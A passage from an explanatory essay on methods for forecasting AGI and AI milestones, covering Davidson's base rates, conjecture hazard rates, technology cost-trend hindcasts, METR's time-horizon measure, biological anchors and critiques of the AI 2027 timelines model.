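A worse problem, as Davidson acknowledges, is that he chose the cases because they succeeded, and a base rate must also include failures. Suppose that for each success on the list, two other fields pursued equally ambitious goals and had not achieved them after 75 years. The share that succeeded within 75 years would then be one in six instead of one in two, and the matching first-trial probability would fall from 1/76 to 1/376. Nobody has counted these failures. Davidson divided his estimate by three to allow for them, adjusted it again because AGI is an unusually ambitious goal, and arrived at 1/300.

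The base rate for ambitious technologies is an informed guess until someone takes a list drawn up before the outcomes were known and counts the successes. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people predicted between 1850 and 1920 and that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, then counting how many arrived.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematics has better records, because a conjecture usually has a date when it was posed and, if settled, a date when it was proved or refuted. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group recorded these dates for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and it updated the list in 2020.

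Many hard conjectures are still open, so averaging the ages at which the others were settled would make conjectures look too easy. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age tᵢ, in years since being posed, at which a conjecture was settled, let dᵢ be the number settled at that age and nᵢ the number still open just before it. The estimated share still open at age t is the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all the ages tᵢ up to t. A conjecture posed 80 years ago and still open counts in nᵢ up to age 80 and then drops out.

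The resulting curve was close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years. That corresponds to a constant hazard rate of ln 2/117, or 0.59% a year, which Davidson rounds to 1/170. On this fit, a conjecture open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week.

This is a little surprising, because mathematicians should settle the easy conjectures first. Bergal warns that the sample may be distorted. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and a conjecture may become notable because it is hard. The list also has few conjectures that stayed open for very long periods.

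Even if the fitted rate is right, the forecast depends on how the forecaster uses it. If AGI is like a conjecture drawn at random from the list, its hazard rate stays at 1/170 and the probability of success between 2021 and 2036 is 9%. Davidson instead treats 1/170 as the probability of success in the first year of research. He then lowers it to 1/234 to account for 64 years of failure, and gets 6%. His choice makes sense for someone who doubts that AGI resembles these conjectures, because the failures are then evidence that AGI is harder. He considers the conjectures the least informative of his reference classes.

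### When the process changes

A past rate is a guide to the future only if the process behind it stays much the same, and in mathematics that process has changed. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) reports that language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. The mathematician Timothy Gowers twice saw GPT 5.6 Pro solve a problem on its first attempt that he had worked on for a considerable time, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

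More people are working on such problems too. In autumn 2025, many people without academic posts became active on a website about mathematical problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). One of the site's most prolific commenters, who works in customer support, took six months off for mathematics, partly because he saw how capable language models were becoming.

None of this gives a new hazard rate, because successes attract more attention than failed attempts and the easiest problems may be solved first. But the old rate could be misleading. At 0.59% a year, mathematicians would settle about 6 of 100 open conjectures in a decade. If AI made the hazard rate ten times higher, the half-life would drop to under 12 years, and they would settle about 45 in the same period.

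Averaging the new cases with the old ones would be a slow way to detect the change. Suppose the historical record covers 10,000 conjecture-years (100 conjectures open for 100 years each) and contains 59 solutions. One year at the new rate adds 100 conjecture-years and about 6 solutions, which raises the overall average from 0.59% to only 0.64%. A forecaster who suspects a change has to give recent years more weight, which means relying on fewer cases.

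The same problem arises when deciding how far back to start counting. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 5000 BC instead of 1956, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, reduces the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. Because technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world, Davidson also tried weighting each year by an estimate of technological progress. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then counted as only 139 modern years, and the probability was 5%.

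Davidson applied a similar idea to the future by counting research effort instead of years. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, the number of trials each year eventually becomes constant. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field, and about 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary ones. This gives 159 failed trials and 40 more by 2036. At 1/300, the probability by 2036 is about 8%, almost double the calendar-year figure. His sources put the growth rate anywhere from 3% to 21%, which would give probabilities from 3% to 11%.

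In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. To compare computing power with research, Davidson used an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Total research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. He also guessed what the largest training run would cost by 2036, using both $100 million and $100 billion. Together with some comparisons to the computing done by brains and by evolution, this version gave a central estimate of 15%.

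Davidson's overall forecast combines the three versions. He gave each an initial weight of 30%, with the other 10% on AGI being impossible, and then reduced the weight of the versions that implied the highest probability of AGI before 2020. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic and optimistic sets of inputs gave 1% and 18% for 2036. He calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025.

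Counting effort corrects for unusually fast growth in a field, but not for a change in how much each unit of effort achieves. AI seems to have brought such a change to mathematics.

### The reference-class problem

An event belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ. AGI is an ambitious goal of a research field, but it would also be a technology that transforms work and society. Davidson counts only two clear examples of such a transformation, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two cases in about 10,000 years give a rate of 1/5000 a year. If such changes are more likely when technology is advancing faster, the same two cases give an annual probability between 1/130 and 1/40 in the 1950s. Davidson uses 1/130 as a ceiling for AGI, since AGI cannot be more likely than transformative technologies as a whole.

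He also checked his method against other technologies that scientists are now trying to develop. If there are ten of these and each gets a high probability, the method will predict far more breakthroughs than usually happen. Expecting fewer than one every twenty years puts the ceiling for each at about 1/100. The table shows what each class implies when a trial is a calendar year:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
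|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a research field | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Technologies that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Other technologies under development | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

The upper limits agree fairly well, but they allow any value down to zero. Only the class of ambitious goals gives a lower limit, and that class has no count of failures. Davidson gave it the most weight because AGI seemed to fit it best. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from an idea to its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson did not work out what these would imply.

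Narrowing the reference class leaves cases that are more like the new one, but fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only AGI. A forecaster can instead spread their credence over several classes and update the weights after each failure. Suppose the forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000. The probability of 64 years of failure is 61% under the higher figure and 94% under the lower, so the weights shift to 39% and 61%. The combined probability of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal. The initial weights still depend on a judgement about which past cases AGI resembles, and the data can't settle that judgement.

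### The dispute over the "outside view"

Psychologists call forecasting from a reference class the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case the inside view. A team designing a school curriculum can plan each stage and add up the times, or it can ask how long other teams took. The plan is likely to leave out unforeseen delays, but the other teams' times include them. Davidson makes a similar argument about forecasting AGI. A detailed forecast requires a list of the remaining steps, which may be wrong. A base rate gives a starting point that doesn't depend on the list, which the forecaster can then adjust up or down.

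Kokotajlo, whose forecasts for the Automated Coder appeared earlier, once agreed that people should use the outside view far more than comes naturally. He reached that conclusion around 2019, the year he reviewed a large forecasting tournament in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, he proposed dropping the term. He had heard people apply it to extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the term gave the other methods a reputation that reference classes had earned.

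One reviewer of the essay replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Another reader saw a real difference between looking for patterns in past events and working out the mechanism behind a new one. Kokotajlo agreed that asking people what they mean was sensible, but still advised abandoning the term. Both sides want forecasters to say which method they used, which matters more than what they call it.

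Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which rest on fewer and looser similarities. One test for a reference class is whether the new case resembles the past ones at least as much as they resemble each other. A new curriculum project easily passes. AGI is harder to place, because the steam engine and the periodic table have so little in common that a class containing both provides little evidence about anything else. Kokotajlo counts Davidson's four classes as a proper use of the method, but by this test they are closer to analogies.

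The weakness of base rates is that they take little account of a technology's current state. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, Davidson's calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 0.27% chance that it will arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts for an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks ranged from 35% to 65% by the end of 2027. The milestones differ slightly, but most of the gap comes from evidence about what AI systems can already do, which Davidson deliberately left out. He recommends a different approach when forecasters can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is improving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip.

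## Extending measured trends to a threshold

When forecasters can measure how fast a technology is improving, they can extend the trend until it reaches a threshold, the value at which they consider the milestone reached. Many technologies have long price records, so researchers can test this method far more thoroughly than a base rate for AGI. They do this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

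### Testing the method on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, hindcast the costs of technologies from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and milk. They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Real costs deviate from this trend, so they also needed to model the deviations.

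The usual approach is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost. An expensive year then counts as a temporary departure, and the forecast goes back to the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in yₜ (negative if the cost is falling), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year's cost builds on the previous year's, so a shock that makes solar panels 20% more expensive stays in the price until other shocks happen to cancel it.

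To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they took the current value of y and added τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will accumulate over the τ years, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The average over m years will also differ somewhat from the true drift, and this mistake grows with every year of the forecast, adding K²τ²/m. In total,

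expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

With five years of past changes, a forecast 20 years ahead has an expected squared error of K²(20 + 80), so its typical error is ten times K. With 20 years of past changes, the typical error is 6.3 times K. New shocks cause most of the error in short forecasts, but error in the drift contributes more once the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with m set to 5. That is a very short record, but it allowed them to make 8,212 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should all follow a single bell-shaped curve, whichever technology they come from and however far ahead the forecast looked. (The curve is Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution because K is itself an estimate.)

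The errors fit one curve well after a correction for the correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which tended to resemble each other and made the real errors larger than the simple formula predicts. A forecaster with a short record for one technology can therefore use the experience of many others to judge how wrong the forecast may be. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, a trend that would cut the price by more than 80% between 2013 and 2030. Farmer and Lafond still gave about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Unlike Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036, this estimate comes from a method tested against thousands of past errors.

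The errors in this test probably understate the risk that a promising trend will stop, because they come only from technologies that went on improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting in the 1960s could not have known which technologies to drop. The records do include some abrupt changes of trend, but these were too rare and too small to spoil the forecasts.

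### Years or production

Moore's law relates progress to time, while Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aeroplanes, relates it to experience, with cost falling by the same percentage each time the total number produced doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two on 51 products and found that they forecast about equally well.

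The reason is that total production usually grows at a steady percentage rate. Suppose it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by 10.6% a year, and the record looks the same whether time or production is responsible. The error formulas match too. For Wright's law, the expected squared error is

K²(τ + (τ²/m) · r_f² / (r_p² + s²)),

where r_p is the average past growth rate of total production, r_f is the future one, and s is how much the past rate varied. If growth was steady and stays the same, the last fraction equals 1 and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law. If past growth was uneven, the fraction is smaller, because the forecaster has seen how costs respond to fast and slow growth.

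The two laws give different forecasts when production changes pace. If a subsidy makes total production double every year instead of every two, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by 20% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%. Wright's law is more useful for judging such a policy, but only if production causes the fall in cost. Lower costs can also increase production, since cheaper products sell better. Wright's law also needs a forecast of production. Lafond and colleagues used the true figures in their tests, but a forecaster would have to guess them. Davidson faced a similar choice when he counted research effort instead of years.

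### From a trend to an arrival date

A trend forecast gives a range of possible costs for each year. To turn it into an arrival-date distribution, the forecaster chooses a threshold cost and works out how likely the technology is to first reach it in each year.

Suppose a machine will become worth buying when its price halves. The price has been falling by about 10% a year, and the typical yearly shock is also about 10%, which is normal for a technology improving at that speed in Farmer and Lafond's data. The forecaster has 20 years of past changes. If the trend continued exactly, the price would halve in 6.9 years, because the logarithm has to fall by a = ln 2 = 0.693. The probability that the price is below the threshold in year t is

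Φ((0.1t − a) / (0.1√(t + t²/20))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After five years this is 22%. But the price may dip below the threshold and rise again, so the probability that it has been below at some point in the five years is higher, at 27%. For most milestones, the first crossing is what counts.

A standard formula for the first crossing gives a 10% date of 3.9 years, a median of 6.5 and a 90% date of 11.7. The distribution has a long tail of late dates, because a slow trend delays the crossing by more than an equally fast one brings it forward. With only five years of past changes, the median is still 6.5 years, but the 90% date moves to about 17. (These figures leave out the correlation between neighbouring shocks and the uncertainty about their size, both of which would widen the distribution further.)

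### How METR measures the time horizon

Forecasters need a measure of ability to predict an AI milestone such as the Automated Coder, because price is seldom the obstacle. The measure they extend most often is the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project uses it as an input to its models and, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, considers it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

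*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. A two-hour horizon does not measure how long the system itself works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI system then attempts each task about six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

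ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes a person t hours. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β). GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

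METR's original task set had 170 tasks, 14 of which took people eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the pace depends on the period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated that it doubled about every 210 days over the whole record, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

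METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

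### How far away a threshold is

A forecaster might start from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, about the longest that METR thought version 1.1 could measure reliably. Reaching a threshold of H hours would then take log₂(H/16) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
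|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

Setting the threshold at a year's work instead of a month's delays the forecast arrival by 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one. Assuming the slower pace instead of the faster one delays it by 10 months for the shorter threshold and 21 for the longer one. A forecaster who considers all four cases equally likely would put the probability of arrival at 50% by the end of March 2028 and 75% by the end of 2028.

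Measurement error matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the dates in the table forward by four months at most. If METR's recruits were systematically faster or slower than typical workers by as much as they differed from each other, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change it. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

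A forecast that starts from a single model's score is much less secure. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, about the same ratio as between a month's work and a year's. Forecasters can reduce this error by fitting the trend to many models, but testing more models would not settle which threshold is right.

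The threshold is hard to choose because most milestones are not defined in hours. For example, nobody has measured what time horizon the Automated Coder requires. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can check. The people who set the completion times were also new to the tasks, while a company's own programmers already know its code. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it.

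Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, a threshold defined by real work is five doublings further away than it looks on METR's scale, which adds 20 to 35 months.

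Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. If so, the real-work trend has a longer doubling time, and the delay will be longer still. But four months is a short record, and he had to infer the METR horizons from a broader index of AI ability, whose suitability critics questioned. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but even a much smaller gap would matter more than the errors in METR's timings.

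### Whether each doubling is alike

The table assumes that the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 hours will take as long as the one from 16 to 32. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the related assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

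The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve was also better than METR's method at predicting results it had not been fitted to. They do not dispute that the measured horizon grew exponentially, but some of the early doublings seem to have needed less progress than later ones. It is impossible to tell from shorter tasks whether tasks that take hundreds of hours contain another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

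Small changes in pace add up over seven doublings. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 2,000 hours after 21 months instead of 28. If each takes 10% longer, it takes 38 months. On the faster path, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 40 months in total, by which time the horizon would be infinite. A forecaster could interpret this to mean, for instance, that AI would complete a task of any length that people can, but no record of finite tasks can confirm it.

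METR compared different curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date). It also saw no sign of the slowdown that would indicate an S-shaped curve. But the start of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit so far is little help in predicting when growth will slow.

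Since then, the shorter doubling times have suggested faster growth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, but cautioned that it might not extend to other abilities. All three measures mainly covered programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can use the results for training. Growth could speed up further if AI makes AI research faster, a possibility that METR investigated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

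For her January 2026 forecast, Cotra had to choose between the old pace and the new one. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent pace might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours and gave an 80% probability that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

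Farmer and Lafond's data give a rough idea of how far progress could depart from a trend like this. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The typical shock was about half the size of the yearly trend for transistors and hard disks, and about as large as the trend for DNA sequencing. If AI progress were as erratic as this, a forecast of the next four years from seven years of data would typically be wrong by 31% to 63%. If the forecast were seven doublings, there might easily be four or ten. So far the time horizon has grown more steadily than that. Its doubling times for 2024 and 2025 correspond to 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year, compared with 1.7 over the whole record. But the record is short, and nobody knows whether AI abilities depart from their trends in the same way as costs.

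### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test can only measure ability within the range of its tasks. Once an AI system completes nearly all of them, few failures remain to show where its limit lies, and the fitted curve depends on a handful of the hardest tasks. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, the last point on the old chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

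Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing four people on a 167-hour task takes up to four months of work, and a 2,000-hour task takes four years. The people may also fail the task. Even in version 1.1, METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that such estimates were more common among the long tasks, so more of the scale depends on judgement as the tasks get longer. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, describes these abilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

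The update also included tasks that require judgement, on which AI did badly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Milestones such as replacing AI researchers may require abilities like these, because researchers have to decide which questions are worth studying.

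A trend in one ability only gives a date for that ability. If a milestone requires two abilities, it arrives when the later one reaches its threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability that AI will be able to do year-long programming tasks by July 2028, and the same probability that it will be able to choose good research questions by then. If the two are independent, the probability of having both is only 25%. If progress in one tends to come with progress in the other, the probability of having both could be as high as 50%. METR has years of data on the first ability and very little on the second, so the better-measured trend can make the whole forecast look more certain than it is.

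### Progress in jumps

Smooth trends can hide long periods without progress. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They counted a year as an advance if the best level so far rose by at least 26%.

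In 77.8% of cases, the advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total improvement on average. The 79.3% figure overstates how uneven progress is, because choosing periods that begin with a large gain guarantees a large first year. The 77.8% figure is better evidence, but it leaves out slow progress. A component that improves by 5% a year never has an advance by this definition, yet it gains 28% in five years.

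M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether 20 additional indicators, including the mix of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers, could help forecasters predict jumps in 204 abilities. Adding these indicators did not improve on forecasts that used only the history of the best level reached in each ability.

When progress comes in sudden jumps, the uncertainty in an arrival date depends on how many jumps remain. Suppose each jump doubles an ability, and jumps come once every five years on average, with a constant hazard rate of 20% a year. A smooth trend would put the next doubling five years away. With random jumps, there is a 10% chance that it arrives within six months, a 50% chance within 3.5 years and a 90% chance within 11.5 years. If the threshold is seven doublings away, short and long waits partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total wait is 38% of its average,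 compared with 100% for a single jump.

AI progress also arrives in steps, because companies release models one at a time. The estimated horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though both estimates are noisy and the size of the step is uncertain. By contrast, ryan_greenblatt saw no very large jumps in the first eight months of 2025, even though companies had greatly increased the computing power they used for training. If jumps stay small compared with the distance to a threshold such as 2,000 hours, they will move the arrival date by months, while a lasting change in the growth rate could move it by years.

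## Models that mix measured inputs with estimated ones

Extending a trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows both the pace and the threshold. When either is in doubt, forecasters can build a model that splits the question into several inputs, called parameters. For an AI milestone, these might be the doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon that the milestone requires, and how much AI will speed up AI research. The forecaster gives each parameter a probability distribution. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each distribution, calculates the arrival date they imply, and repeats this thousands of times. If the milestone arrives before 2030 in 4,000 out of 10,000 runs, the model gives a 40% probability of arrival by then.

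Running a simulation more times makes its forecast curve smoother but adds no evidence about the inputs. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a milestone is between 4 and 16 doublings away, and 80% sure that each doubling takes between 4 and 5 months. If both follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the wait has a median of 36 months and an 80% range of 18 to 72 months. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the number of doublings. Measuring the doubling time perfectly would leave the range unchanged to the nearest month, while narrowing the number of doublings to between 5.7 and 11.3 would shrink it to 25 to 51 months.

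Some inputs with little evidence behind them barely affect the forecast. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, one of which is how much research progress depends on labour compared with computing power. METR put labour's share anywhere from 12% to 35%, but changing it barely changed the forecast date, because both labour and computing power grow quickly in the model. The date depended much more on how fast software improvements become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a larger share of the work.

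### Biological anchors

Early forecasts of this kind compared computers with brains. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on how many operations per second the brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

In a 2020 report usually called "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. She combined this requirement with the price of computing, the amount developers would spend on training and the rate at which algorithms would improve. Spending and price determine how much computing a developer can buy, and better algorithms let the developer do more with it. The total, adjusted for better algorithms, is called effective compute. Cotra's milestone was AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and in her model it arrives when effective compute reaches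 the requirement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives her median as 2050.

Computing prices had a long record, and tests such as the image-recognition one Davidson used showed how fast some algorithms were improving. Past spending was roughly known, but future spending depended on decisions investors had yet to make. Nobody had measured how much compute the milestone would require. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that this depended partly on how much data a system must process to tell whether a change has made it better or worse. If that takes a day's worth of data instead of a minute's, the requirement rises 1,440-fold. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, this increase alone would delay the milestone by more than six years.

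Davidson's later Full Takeoff Model kept the brain-based requirement and added AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents results from 10,000 runs of the model, and a second set with more aggressive assumptions about the requirement. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating those inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Even the inputs with good records could shift the date by about a decade, because he still had to predict how they would grow.

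### The model behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published *Timelines Forecast* in April to support the AI 2027 scenario. They based their model on tests of AI ability instead of comparisons with the brain. Their milestone was the superhuman coder, which is more demanding than the later Automated Coder. A company that reached it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

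The simpler of their two methods extended METR's time horizon, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The table sorts its main inputs by how well evidence supported them, with Lifland's values:

| Input | Median and 80% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes, no range | Measured by METR |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Inferred from METR's data for different periods |
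| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Inferred from past falls in AI prices |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Guessed |
| Horizon required | 10 years of work (1 month to 1,200 years) | Guessed |
| Change in doubling time | 45% constant, 45% shrinking, 10% lengthening | Guessed, partly from a recent speed-up |

Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, or 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in the shrinking case, it takes 37. The range for the required horizon covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years at the constant pace. A factor-of-two error in METR's measurement would shift the date by only 4.5 months.

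The model then accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the date forward. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

Lifland preferred the second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added the time needed to overcome the remaining obstacles, such as handling very large codebases. Lifland's median estimates of these added times sum to about 43 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while those of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch sum to 75 months. The same model gave an overall median of 2028 with Lifland's estimates and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

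Some of these inputs had little data behind them. To estimate one of the gaps, learning to work without automatic feedback, Lifland guessed how long AI would take to manage without one form of feedback, how much harder the whole problem was, and how much of it earlier progress would already have solved. He multiplied the three guesses and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

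### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), and objected mainly to the curve with shrinking doubling times. Those times add up to 45 months (4.5 months divided by 10%), so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Another reader started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and still got a median of 2035. With constant doubling times, the extra doublings alone would have added more than 13 years.

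The 10% was a single fixed number, although the date depends heavily on it. The 16.3 doublings take 28 months if each is 15% shorter than the last, and 51 months if each is 5% shorter. Lifland replaced the fixed 10% with a range in an update the following month. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months.

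AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the assumption that doubling times shrink. METR defines the horizon by how long tasks take people, so an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. To reach that in a finite time, the doubling times must shrink at some point. The group also argued that very long tasks all draw on similar planning skills, so an AI that can handle one should soon handle longer ones. It concluded that it should have given this kind of growth more than 45% probability. These arguments support an eventual acceleration, but they don't show when it starts or how strong it is, and the arrival date depends on both.

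titotal also ran the model backwards to see what it implied about the past. By this calculation, AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The mismatch came largely from an error in the code. In an example that Lifland and Jurkovic give, research halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting the error delayed the median by about nine months.

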